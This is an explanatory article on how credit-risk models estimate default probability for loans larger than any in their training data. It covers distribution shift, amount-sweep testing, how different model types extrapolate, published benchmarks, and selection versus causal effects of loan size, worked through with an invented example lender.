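# Credit models and loan amounts above their training range

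## The problem and an example lender

A credit model is a statistical model that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Banks and online lenders use these models to approve or refuse applications, and often to set the interest rate. A lender builds its model from records of past loans. Lenders cap the size of their loans, so those records stop at a certain amount. If someone applies for several times that amount, most models will still return an estimate, but the lender has no past loans of that size to check it against.

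### How a credit model is built

The modeller begins with a sample of past accounts and marks each one good or bad according to what the borrower had done by the end of a fixed period. The period and the definition of "bad" vary. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for the US deposit insurer's bank examiners with text from 2007, lists payments 90 days or more late and written-off loans among the usual signs of a bad account for borrowers with sound credit. FICO scores, the best-known US consumer credit scores, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind within 24 months. The FDIC chapter describes a normal sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid (the problem of selective labels), so the modeller has to infer their outcomes.

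Each account also comes with features, which are facts the lender had when the borrower applied, such as past repayment, current debts and time with the present employer. The modeller may start with hundreds of these and keep the few that best separate good accounts from bad. In a traditional scorecard, each feature's value earns points, and the total is the score. Machine-learning models can be far larger. Upstart (2020), a US company whose lending model several banks and credit unions use, told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that the model used more than 800 variables and had trained on over 9 million repayment events.

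A raw score only ranks applicants against one another. To get a probability, the lender calibrates the score by matching it to the default rates of past borrowers with similar scores. The result is the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a stated period. The lender then picks a cut-off and approves the applicants who meet it. Some lenders also have a person review applications with scores in a set band.

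Before the model goes into use, someone other than its designer tests it, often on accounts held back from the sample. Those accounts come from the same records and have the same maximum amount, so even an excellent result doesn't show how the model performs on larger loans. The FDIC asks that the sample resemble the population the lender will score. It says, for example, that a bank offering subprime loans, which go to people with weak credit records, should not rely on a model designed only for prime borrowers.

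### Where the loan amount enters

A credit model can use the loan amount as a feature. Upstart's model assesses each combination of applicant, loan amount and loan duration, so the same person can have one probability of default (PD) for $5,000 and another for $15,000. The model also sets the maximum amount the person may borrow.

The loan amount also enters the model through ratios, such as the monthly payment divided by monthly income. Lenders sometimes set a hard limit on such a ratio. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) reports that Upstart automatically refused applicants whose debt-to-income ratio, as Upstart measured it, exceeded 50%.

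Ratios can hide the loan amount, though. Suppose, for illustration, that a borrower repays 112% of a 36-month loan in equal monthly instalments. Someone who earns $5,000 a month and borrows $10,000 pays $311 a month, or 6.2% of income. Someone who earns $20,000 a month and borrows $40,000 pays $1,244, which is also 6.2%. A model that receives only the ratio cannot tell the two loans apart, and a lender that checks only the ratio will find nothing unusual in the second.

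### Expected loss and the example lender

A PD alone does not tell a lender what a loan is likely to cost. The standard calculation, which appears in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), an account of international capital rules for banks, needs two more quantities. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount outstanding when a borrower defaults. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount that the lender loses, after whatever it manages to recover. Then:

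Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

The Basel Committee's PD covers one year. The example below uses a PD for the whole life of the loan, which suits a lender deciding whether to make the loan. Lenders treat expected loss as an ordinary cost of doing business and cover it partly through the price they charge.

The example lender and its figures are invented. It has made 36-month loans of $1,000 to $10,000, with a mean of $5,000. Its training maximum, the largest loan amount in the data the model was trained on, is therefore $10,000. LGD is 60%. For simplicity, EAD is the full loan amount. This overstates losses, because a borrower who defaults in the second year has usually repaid some of the loan. A repaid loan earns the lender 12% of its amount. At a PD of 10%, a $5,000 loan has an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $300.

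The lender gains 12% of the amount with probability 1 − PD and loses 60% of it with probability PD. For a loan of amount A, that gives:

Expected profit = A × [0.12 × (1 − PD) − 0.60 × PD] = A × (0.12 − 0.72 × PD)

This is zero when PD = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60) = 16.7%, the break-even PD. On average, the lender makes money below this PD and loses money above it.

An applicant now asks for $40,000, four times the training maximum and eight times the mean loan.

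| Loan amount (illustrative) | Earned if repaid | Lost if the borrower defaults | Expected profit lost per extra percentage point of PD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $5,000 | $600 | $3,000 | $36 |
| $10,000 | $1,200 | $6,000 | $72 |
| $40,000 | $4,800 | $24,000 | $288 |

The amount cancels out of the break-even PD, so the same 16.7% applies to the $40,000 loan if the 12% and the 60% still hold there. They may not, and an LGD of 80%, for example, would lower the break-even PD to 13.0%. The cost of a wrong PD does grow with the amount. One default at $40,000 would lose as much as 40 repaid loans of average size earn.

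### What kind of shift the application represents

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The lender now receives applications for loans above $10,000, but its training data contain no loans that large, so there is a shift. Statisticians classify shifts by what has changed. Here, *x* denotes the features of an application and *y* the outcome, repaid or defaulted.

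In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome, *p(y | x)*, stays the same. For the $40,000 applicant, this would mean that the chance of default for a person with this income and history, on a loan of this size, has not changed. But the lender has never measured that chance, because it has not made such loans before.

Concept shift is a change in *p(y | x)*, the relation between the inputs and the outcome. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution shift* gives this general definition. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the term more narrowly and introduces it through changes in what a label means. Suppose that the prospect of a $40,000 loan draws people whom other lenders have refused, and that the application form does not record refusals. These applicants may then default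 more often than past borrowers with exactly the same income and credit history.

Whether a move to larger loans is covariate shift or concept shift can depend on the model's features. If larger loans are riskier and the model includes the loan amount, the move can be pure covariate shift. If the model omits the amount, the move changes the default rate among people with identical features, which is concept shift, so omitting the amount does not avoid the problem.

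*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (Wang, 2026) explains that the usual remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training data. If loans of $9,000 to $10,000 made up 2% of the old data and make up 10% of new applications, the modeller counts each old loan of that size five times. This works only where there is overlap, which means that every kind of case the model will score also occurs in the training data. At $40,000 the calculation divides by zero, because the old data contains no loans of that size. The textbook gives the required weight as infinite, but there is no old loan to apply it to.

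Without overlap, any PD for this applicant is an extrapolation, a prediction for inputs outside the region that the training data cover. It depends on how the chosen type of model continues beyond $10,000, which differs greatly between types. An application is out of range if the amount is above the training maximum, which is the simplest case, or if the training data do not contain its combination of amount and other features. A request for $9,000 from someone who earns $900 a month would be out of range if the lender has never made a loan like it.

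### Why this is easier to see than a recession

Most discussion of failing credit models concerns change over time. In a recession, borrowers default more often even when their incomes and the amounts they request resemble those of past borrowers, and nothing on the application form shows the change. Slower changes in who applies can be just as hard to spot. Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Out-Of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, stress that a model's measured performance becomes unstable as loan portfolios and the economy change. *How magic a bullet is machine learning for credit analysis?*, an analysis of loans from a large online lender, says that complex models can perform poorly on loans outside their sample, probably because of drift over time.

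A lender often learns of such changes from the outcomes of loans it has already made. Wang's procedure for diagnosing a weakening model, for example, starts from a fall in the KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers. The lender can't calculate this statistic for a group of loans until enough of them have turned out good or bad. The procedure then checks whether chance, a changed mix of products or covariate shift explains the fall, and treats whatever these don't explain as a sign that the model itself has deteriorated.

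The lender needs none of this for the $40,000 application. It can compare the loan amount with the training maximum on the day the application arrives and see that the amount is out of range. This check doesn't provide the missing PD, but the lender can at least avoid relying on the wrong one.

Researchers have studied this subject less than how to choose the best model. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reviews a comparison of forty-one classifiers on eight credit datasets and describes the research on distribution shift in credit scoring as a smaller body of work.

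### How lenders come to score such applications

The simplest way for loan amounts to exceed a credit model's training range is for the lender to raise its maximum. Lending Club (2011), a US online lender, raised its limit on personal loans from $25,000 to $35,000 because customers wanted larger loans, mainly for home improvements. To support the change, its announcement cited investors' returns of 10.30% a year on loans above $20,000, against 9.68% across the platform. Those loans were all within the old limit, and returns are a poor guide to default risk because a lender can charge riskier borrowers more. When the limit rose again in 2016, deBanked's *Lending Club Loan Size Cap Raised to $40,000 (Should Investors Be Worried?)*, a trade press article, reported that $35,000 loans had brought higher returns than smaller loans but also higher losses. Its author, Sean Murray, added that the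 company had no recession data for loans above $25,000 because it had made none until the recession was over. The limit has since reached $60,000, according to LendingClub's *How much can I borrow?*.

A new product or sales channel can have the same effect without anyone deciding to extend the model. For example, a lender might start offering loans through building contractors, whose customers need to borrow more than people who come to its website. Wang notes that new products and channels have no counterpart in the earlier data, so a validator has no similar loans to compare them with. Manning's *Distribution shift*, a textbook chapter, opens with a fictional telephone company that offers credit through partner banks after expanding from India into several African countries.

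A lender that buys or shares a model may not know its training maximum. Upstart's partners each set their own range of loan sizes, but one model serves them all and learns from every loan on the platform. A partner that set its maximum well above everyone else's would need scores for loan sizes where the shared data were thin or absent. Banks that buy models may not receive the underlying data or code, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US banking agencies issued jointly. The agencies recommend extra analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original use, and note that even a sound model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it. Their guidance is not enforceable, and they expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

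Sometimes the cause is only a missing input check. An applicant who wants $4,000 types an extra zero, the form accepts it, and the software passes $40,000 to the model.

Distribution shift is also a standard concern in AI safety. Huang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Distribution Shifts*, treats it as a persistent problem for machine learning. The usual danger is a confident output with no warning. Unless someone has built in a check, the example lender's software will display a PD of 6% for a $40,000 loan in the same format as a PD of 6% for a $4,000 loan.

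## Testing what the model predicts above the training maximum

A lender can see immediately what PD its model gives a large loan by entering invented applications for $15,000, $20,000 or $40,000. This costs almost nothing, and it often shows that the PD depends mainly on which type of model the lender chose. To learn whether the PD is right, the lender has to wait for repayments on real loans.

### How to run an amount sweep

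An amount sweep takes one applicant and changes only the amount requested.

1. Pick an applicant whose original request lies within the training range, and hold income, credit history and the other features fixed.
2. Raise the amount in small steps, from inside the training range to the largest amount the application form accepts.
3. At each step, recalculate every feature that depends on the amount, such as the monthly payment divided by income.
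4. Run each version through the whole production system and plot the final PD against the amount.
5. Repeat with other applicants, and with rival models that fit the existing loans about equally well.

If the tester raises the loan amount without recalculating the ratios that depend on it, the model receives an impossible application, in which someone borrows $40,000 but makes the monthly payments on $10,000. Testing the model file alone can also mislead. Lending software often caps extreme inputs, so a request for $40,000 may reach the model as $10,000. Some lenders convert raw scores to probabilities of default (PDs) with a table whose top band has no upper limit, so every score in that band gets the same PD. Either practice can make the final PD level off as the loan amount rises, even if the model's own predictions would not.

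The rival models should be of different types. Three tree ensembles would all give a flat line for amounts above $10,000, for reasons explained below, so their agreement would not be evidence that the line is right.

Statisticians call this kind of curve an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, and common software can draw one. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) notes that such plots usually run from the smallest to the largest value in the data. For the example lender, a plot over that range would stop at $10,000, where the sweep needs to begin.

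Nobody can inspect a curve for every applicant and feature, so Inouye and colleagues have a computer search for the ones worth looking at. One of their measures compares two models' curves for the same applicant:

U = ∫ L(f(t), g(t)) dt, from t = a to t = b

Here f(t) and g(t) are the two models' predictions when the feature has the value t, and L measures how much they differ, for example by the squared difference. The lender could set a to $10,000 and b to $40,000. The applicants with the largest U are those whose PDs depend most on the choice of model.

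The same paper shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different curves of this kind. On a set of 1,000 German loan applications, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network all had test accuracies close to 62%. The paper then searched among 100 applicants for each model's least monotonic curve, the one furthest from always rising or always falling. This curve was nearly monotonic for both tree models but far from monotonic for the neural network.

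Changing one feature at a time can also produce unrealistic applicants. Raising the loan amount step by step for someone who earns $900 a month soon leads to loans that no one with that income would request. Most of the test applicants should be people who might want $40,000, but a few who wouldn't are still worth including, because a typing error can create that kind of application.

*Interpret and Stress-Test Deep Learning Networks for Probability of Default*, a MATLAB tutorial by MathWorks, tests a PD model outside its training range, using simulated loans and varying their age and the state of the economy instead of the amount. The data cover loans one to eight years old, and the tutorial uses a neural network to predict PDs up to year 15. It also sets economic growth to −1% and then −2%, when the lowest figure in the data is −0.59%, and sets stock-market returns below their range in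 the data. The PDs moved in the expected directions, but for borrowers with high-risk scores they rose surprisingly little from one bad scenario to the next. MathWorks interprets this as a sign that the model's predictions have a built-in upper limit. The validation and test data could not have shown this, because they covered the same range as the training data.

### Three models that agree at $10,000

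The example lender's figures are again invented. A is the loan amount in thousands of dollars for one applicant whose other features stay fixed. The lender has two candidate formulas for the log-odds of default, ln(PD / (1 − PD)). Logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards, uses log-odds because they can take any value, while a PD must stay between 0 and 1.

Model 1: log-odds = −3.2 + 0.08 × A

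Model 2: log-odds = −3.316 + 0.398 × ln A

Each extra $1,000 multiplies the odds of default by about 1.08 in model 1, while each doubling of the amount multiplies them by about 1.32 in model 2. Both are ordinary choices, and a modeller might take the logarithm simply because most loans are small and a few are large.

Both models give a PD of 4.6% at $2,000 and 8.3% at $10,000. At $5,000 they give 5.7% and 6.4%, and their predictions differ by at most about 0.7 percentage points between $1,000 and $10,000. The lender's tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees, also gives 8.3% at $10,000.

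| Loan amount (illustrative) | PD, model 1 | PD, model 2 | PD, tree ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10,000 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| $15,000 | 11.9% | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| $20,000 | 16.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| $30,000 | 31.0% | 12.3% | 8.3% |
| $40,000 | 50.0% | 13.6% | 8.3% |
| Expected profit at $40,000 | −$9,600 | +$880 | +$2,400 |

The last row uses the lender's profit formula, amount × (0.12 − 0.72 × PD). The lender would refuse the $40,000 loan under model 1 and approve it under either of the other models. The profit estimates for this loan differ by up to $12,000. Model 1's predicted PD passes the break-even level of 16.7% at about $19,900 and model 2's at about $73,000, while the tree ensemble's never reaches it.

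The lender's records provide little evidence about which of the two formulas is better. At $5,000, their predicted default rates differ by 0.7 percentage points. The lender would need about 4,500 loans of that size before this difference was twice the standard error of the observed default rate, and even then chance could easily hide it. A lender with far more loans could learn which formula fits better up to $10,000, but the relation between loan amount and default might still change above that.

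The two formulas can have the same AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of model quality, even when their predictions differ widely. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher PD than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Both formulas give a higher PD for a larger amount, so they rank loans that differ only in amount in the same order. Their AUC on those loans is therefore identical, even if the set includes $40,000 loans for which one model gives a PD of 50% and the other 13.6%.

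### How each type of model continues past the data

Logistic regression applies the same formula above the training maximum. The PD will be about right if the formula also holds for large loans, but nothing in the calculation will show whether it does. Curved terms are especially risky. Suppose the modeller adds a squared term and fits the curve through model 2's values at $2,000, $5,000 and $10,000. The new curve stays within half a percentage point of model 2 from $1,000 to $10,000, but it peaks near $10,800 and then falls. At $40,000 its PD is 0.008%, or less than one default in 10,000 loans.

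A decision tree sorts loans by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount exceeds $8,500. All loans in the same final group, called a leaf, get the same prediction. The algorithm places its splits between values in the training data, so the highest possible split on the amount is below the training maximum. A loan of $40,000 therefore lands in the same leaf as an otherwise identical loan of $10,000. An ensemble adds or averages the predictions of many trees, so its prediction is also flat above $10,000. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (Numata and Tanaka, 2020) shows this on simple artificial data, where a random forest repeated the value of the nearest training points while linear regression followed the trend.

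Scorecards often behave the same way. If the top loan-amount bin is "$7,500 and above", a $40,000 loan gets the same points as an $8,000 loan.

Lenders sometimes add a monotonic constraint, which prevents the predicted PD from falling as the loan amount rises. This rules out some odd curves within the training range, but it still allows a flat line, so it doesn't raise the tree ensemble's predicted PD of 8.3% for loans above the training maximum.

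Numata and Tanaka's method fits a small linear regression in each leaf, so that predictions continue the local trend beyond the data. This worked well on artificial examples, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy in predicting the water solubility of 1,290 chemical compounds. A lender that used the method would be assuming that risk keeps rising above $10,000 at the rate found among its largest loans, instead of assuming that it stops rising there.

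Neural networks commonly use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A network of such units divides all possible applications into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. As the loan amount keeps rising, the application eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the log-odds change at a constant rate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network's predictions quickly become linear along any straight line out from the origin, where every input is zero. The remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes squared-error loss and the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. In experiments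 with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training data.

These conditions don't quite match a credit model. A PD network normally minimises a different loss, and a sweep that changes only the amount doesn't usually run along a line from the origin. The network still has a finite number of regions, so the curve will eventually straighten, but the theorem does not give the rate for this case.

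A network that extrapolates linearly may also have the wrong slope. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks extrapolated linear relations well when the training data extended in every direction from the origin, and much less well when some directions were missing. Loan records lack many directions. For instance, few lenders have given very large loans to people with very low incomes. The networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic and square-root relations, so they would probably fail to extrapolate a default risk that rose and then levelled off.

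A PD network turns its log-odds into a probability, so if the log-odds keep changing at a constant rate as the loan amount rises, the PD eventually approaches 0 or 1. Suppose two networks both predict a PD of 8.3% at $10,000, and their log-odds are linear in the loan amount from $9,000 upwards. The log-odds rise by 0.2 per $1,000 in the first network and fall by 0.05 per $1,000 in the second. At $9,000 their PDs are 6.9% and 8.7%, a difference that a few hundred loans could not reliably confirm. At $40,000 their PDs are 97% and 2%.

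*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number, a ReLU classifier's probability for one of its classes approaches 1. The proof assumes that the network's scores for different classes don't have identical slopes in the outermost regions, which is a weak condition. Either class could be the one favored, so the PD could approach 0 or 1. The theorem doesn't specify how large the multiplier must be, and it scales up every input at once, not just the loan amount. It therefore doesn't prove that a PD at four times the training maximum will be extreme. It does imply that dividing the log-odds by a constant, a common fix for overconfident models, only moves the problem to larger inputs.

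Other models base each prediction on how close the new case is to past ones. The influence of a past loan fades with distance, and far from all the data the model falls back on a fixed value. Hein and colleagues showed that a radial basis function network, which works this way, gives every class about the same probability at that distance. With two classes, repaid and defaulted, that means a PD of about 50%. The support vector regression in Numata and Tanaka's comparison returned to a constant close to the average of its training data.

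Gaussian processes, which give a range of uncertainty with each prediction, can revert to their prior in the same way. The prior is the prediction the modeller specified before adding any data. If the prior is an average PD of 6%, the predicted PD for the example applicant will fall from 8.3% towards 6% as the amount grows. If the prior contains an upward trend, the PD will follow that trend. The stated uncertainty normally widens as the data run out, which could serve as a warning, but the loan officer won't see it if the software displays only the PD.

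Two models can predict the same PD for different reasons. Model 1 gives 50% at $40,000 because it continues a trend, while a radial basis function network might give 50% because no past loan is close enough to influence the result. A reviewer can't tell these cases apart from the final PD alone, but the plotted curves make the difference fairly obvious.

Developers train tabular foundation models, a newer type, in advance on very large numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. The lender supplies its past loans with the new application, and the model returns a PD without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a leading model of this type, describes the model's class probabilities as a weighted average of the outcomes in the supplied data, so its PD is a kind of weighted default rate among past loans. Parts of the system also compress extreme inputs, which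 could make $40,000 look much like $10,000. This suggests a fairly flat curve above the training maximum. However, the weights can still shift as the amount rises, so only a sweep would show what the model does.

### Why ratio features can move a flat prediction

The tree ensemble's PD stayed at 8.3% because the loan amount was the only feature that changed. Real models usually also contain ratios. Suppose the lender charges 15% annual interest on its 36-month loans, and the 12% it earns on a repaid loan is what remains after funding and other costs. The monthly payment is then $347 on a $10,000 loan and $1,387 on a $40,000 loan. For an applicant who earns $5,000 a month, the payment rises from 6.9% of income to 27.7%.

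A payment of 27.7% of income may well be within the training range, because someone who earns $1,250 a month and borrows $10,000 has the same ratio. A tree that splits on the ratio would then send the $40,000 application to a leaf with such borrowers, and the PD would jump.

The jump may not make the PD more accurate. None of the lender's past borrowers with an income of $5,000 had a ratio above 6.9% on a 36-month loan, since none borrowed more than $10,000. The new PD therefore comes from people in a very different position. After the monthly payment, the person with the small loan has $903 left to live on, while the person with the large one has $3,613. To isolate the effect of the ratios, the tester can run the sweep twice, once with the ratios recalculated and once with them frozen, and compare the curves. The frozen version describes an impossible loan, so it is useful only for this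 comparison.

For applicants with high incomes, the ratio may stay within its ordinary range. A sweep of the same model can show a steep rise or very little movement depending on the income chosen, so it is worth running for several incomes.

### What published tests have found

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows clearly how different models extrapolate. The 23 November 2026 version of the benchmark turns 114 mathematics problems into small computer programs. 100 of the problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and 14 from AIME, an American competition. Each program produces a table of 2,048 rows, with the quantities in the problem as inputs and the exact answer as the output. For example, one problem might yield a table of prices, discounts and tax rates with the final cost of each purchase.

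In the main test, each method used 128 rows per problem, 102 for training and 26 for testing. The researchers sorted the rows by answer and kept the largest fifth for testing, so 96.2% of the GSM8K test answers were larger than every training answer. For comparison, they also split the rows at random. They counted a prediction as correct if it rounded to the right whole number. They also measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average test answer, and negative for worse ones.

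| Method, on the 100 GSM8K tasks | Correct, random split | Correct, largest answers | Median R², largest answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four tree ensembles | 4.6–5.2% | 0.0–0.2% | −5.22 to −3.35 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Symbolic regression | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

The tree ensembles could not predict the largest answers, because their predictions cannot exceed the largest value in training. TabPFN v2.5, an earlier version of the foundation model described above, followed the general trend but seldom gave the exact answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, received the rows as text, with the column names. It found the exact rule in about a third of the tasks, but its negative R² shows that it was often badly wrong elsewhere. An answer of "unknown" counted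 as zero, which may have lowered its R². Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the numbers, did best.

More data of the same kind barely helped on the largest answers. With 2,048 rows instead of 128, TabPFN v2.5 gave 22.5 percentage points more correct answers on the random split but only 0.4 points more on the largest answers. This gives a lender reason to doubt that another 100,000 loans below $10,000 would make the PD at $40,000 much more reliable.

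The benchmark is only indirectly relevant to default prediction. Its answers contain no noise, and each comes from a fixed rule that still holds beyond the training data. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on chance, and nobody knows whether the relation between loan size and default stays the same above $10,000. The lender also has to predict from loan amounts outside the training range, but the outcome is always either repayment or default. TabularMath instead tests answers outside the training range, mostly using inputs within it. In 82.3% of the test rows for the largest answers, every main input was within its training range.

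*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine such models on three real datasets, one of which covers repayment of home equity credit lines, which are loans secured on a borrower's house. The models received 2,220 past cases from that dataset. The researchers compared the models' AUC on 278 similar cases with their AUC on 6,914 cases from a group with a very different repayment rate. Across all three datasets, the average loss of AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. The paper concludes that every model got worse, although its breakdown includes a few small improvements.

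The home equity dataset comes from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a collection of 15 prediction tasks, which divides the borrowers by a third party's estimate of their risk rather than by loan size. In that earlier study, well-tuned conventional models lost about 23 percentage points of accuracy on the same task. The contrast with the small losses of AUC comes partly from the different models and partly from the different measures. AUC measures how well a model ranks borrowers, and the ranking can stay fairly good even when the model's PDs are much too low for the whole group.

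The closest match to the lender's problem is *Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation in Credit Risk Problems* (Kaiktzoglou, 2022), a master's thesis from the National Technical University of Athens. Using 113,534 Lending Club loans, Kaiktzoglou trained models on smaller loans and tested them on larger ones. One version used loans under $10,000 for training and loans over $10,000 for testing. Another used loans under $15,000 and over $25,000, and the most extreme used loans under $10,000 and over $30,000.

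The thesis tested whether transfer learning, a family of methods for adapting a model to new data, would help. One method, which reweights the training loans to resemble the large ones, raised the AUC of gradient-boosted trees by about 9% in the two milder versions. In the most extreme version, it lowered the AUC by about 8% at three of the four sample sizes. This fits what one would expect of reweighting when the training loans don't overlap with the large ones.

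However, the thesis reports only AUC for these loans, which gives little evidence of whether the unadapted models' PDs were right. Logistic regression had an AUC of about 99% without adaptation, which is implausibly high for predicting default from an application. The data include the late fees the borrower had paid so far, which a lender learns only after making the loan. This variable, or a similar one, probably revealed the outcome.

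Inouye and colleagues ran a small experiment on loans below the training range. They trained a neural network on the 884 German loans above 1,000 marks and tested it on the 116 smaller ones. Its accuracy was 80% on the larger loans and 76% on the smaller. With so few test loans, a gap of four points could easily be chance, and a model that predicts well below its training range may still fail above it.

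No published study appears to have trained a model on small loans, using only what the lender knew at application, and compared its predicted PDs with actual default rates on loans several times larger. A lender can run a version of this test on its own records. The example lender could train its rival models on loans of up to $2,500 and use them to predict the default rate of its $10,000 loans.

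Such a test can distinguish models that ordinary validation cannot. Suppose model 2 is the true relation, so 8.3% of borrowers default at $10,000. A straight line in the log-odds through model 2's values at $1,000 and $2,500 would predict a PD of 24% at that amount, and a few hundred $10,000 loans would be enough to reveal the error. The result would be evidence against straight-line extrapolation between $2,500 and $10,000. The lender would still have no loans to check between $10,000 and $40,000, and the people who borrow such amounts may differ from its past customers in ways that no formula for the amount can capture.

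## Judging what small-loan records say about large loans

The example lender cannot learn how people would repay loans above $10,000 just by using a better algorithm. Two worlds could have identical outcomes for every loan of up to $10,000, yet 6% of people who borrowed $40,000 would default in one and 40% in the other. The lender would have the same records in both worlds, so any algorithm it trained on them would give the $40,000 applicant the same PD. That PD would be wrong by at least 17 percentage points in one of the worlds. To find out which world it is in, the lender needs either the outcomes of larger loans or an assumption about how risk changes above $10,000.

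### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The records are hard to interpret even below $10,000. When someone asks how risk depends on loan size, they may mean any of these:

- the observed pattern, which is how the default rate varies with amount among people who have already borrowed
- the causal effect, which is how the same people's default risk would change if they borrowed more
- the new-applicant risk, which is the default rate on large loans among the people who apply for them once the lender offers them

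Let D(a) be 1 if a person would default on a loan of amount a, and 0 otherwise. The observed pattern is P(D(a) = 1 | borrowed a), plotted against a. The causal effect of moving one group of people from amount a to amount b is P(D(b) = 1) − P(D(a) = 1) within that group. The new-applicant risk at $40,000 is P(D(40,000) = 1 | applies for $40,000 once the lender offers it). A model trained on past loans estimates the observed pattern, but a lender deciding on a $40,000 loan needs the new-applicant risk.

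The observed pattern can rise with loan size even when the causal effect of a larger loan is negative. Suppose the example lender has two kinds of customer, steady and stretched, whose application forms look the same.

| Illustrative figures | Steady | Stretched | All borrowers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of $5,000 loans | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Default rate at $5,000 | 4% | 16% | 7% |
| Number of $10,000 loans | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
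| Default rate at $10,000 | 3% | 13% | 9% |

Both kinds of customer default less often on the larger loan, perhaps because it lets them pay off more expensive debts. The overall default rate still rises from 7% to 9% because stretched customers take most of the larger loans. If the 1,000 people with $5,000 loans had borrowed $10,000 instead, 5.5% of them would have defaulted. The rise of 2 percentage points is therefore the sum of a causal effect of −1.5 points and a selection effect of +3.5 points. Economists call the selection effect adverse selection, and they usually call a positive causal effect moral hazard, even if the borrower can't afford the bigger payment.

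Suppose that at $40,000 the default rates would be 6% for steady customers and 25% for stretched ones. If four in five applicants for such loans are stretched, the new-applicant risk is 21.2%, above the lender's break-even PD of 16.7%. If only one in ten is stretched, the risk is 7.9%. The lender's records contain neither the two default rates at $40,000 nor the mix of steady and stretched customers who would apply.

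### What studies of loan size have found

To separate the causal effect from selection, researchers look for similar people who received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their risk. Dobbie and Skiba (2013), in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, found them among customers of US payday lenders. Payday loans range from $100 to $500 and fall due on the borrower's next payday, usually in about two weeks. Some lenders offered them in steps of $50, up to half of a borrower's two-week pay. Someone who earned $600 in two weeks could borrow $300, while someone who earned $599 could borrow only $250. They should be alike in most other ways, so a jump in the default rate at the threshold probably reflects the size of the loan.

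The study covers 9,473 first loans of this kind, of which about 19.5% ended in default. People just above a threshold borrowed roughly $20 more on average than people just below it, and they defaulted less often. This works out to a drop in the default rate of 4.4 to 6.4 percentage points for an extra $50. But when Dobbie and Skiba compared past borrowers by loan size, an extra $50 was associated with a default rate 1.0 to 2.3 points higher. The gap between the two results, 5.4 to 8.7 points, is their estimate of selection, the effect of riskier people choosing larger loans, which also made larger loans look riskier in the example lender's table.

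The threshold estimates are imprecise: one of them, a fall of 6.35 points, has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 12 points. A second design used about 130,000 loans from lenders that let people borrow any amount up to half their pay, with a state cap of $300 or $500. Once a loan reached the cap, higher pay barely increased it. Dobbie and Skiba found that the relation between pay and default bent at the same point. The bend implied that an extra $50 lowered the default rate by 4.6 points around the $300 cap and by 1.6 points around the $500 cap. The two caps applied in different states, so the comparison is rough, but the effect does not seem to be the same at every loan size. It also can't continue for long, because at 4.4 points per $50, default would fall from 19.5% to zero after about $220 of extra borrowing.

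In subprime car lending, the causal effect is the opposite, and borrowing more makes default more likely. Adams, Einav and Levin (2009) estimated the effect using differences in car prices and minimum down payments, which change how much a buyer has to borrow. Dobbie and Skiba report the estimate as a 16% increase in a given borrower's probability of default for each extra $1,000. People who borrowed an extra $1,000 for reasons the data did not show had an 18% higher default rate. Both figures are relative, so a 16% increase would raise a 10% probability of default to 11.6%.

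When both effects are positive, a lender has good reason to cap its loans. In this car market, expected repayments stopped growing once the loan reached about $10,000 to $12,000, depending on the buyer's risk group. Above that, the extra defaults cost the lender more than the extra debt brought in. The lender limited loan sizes by requiring a minimum down payment, which was higher for riskier buyers.

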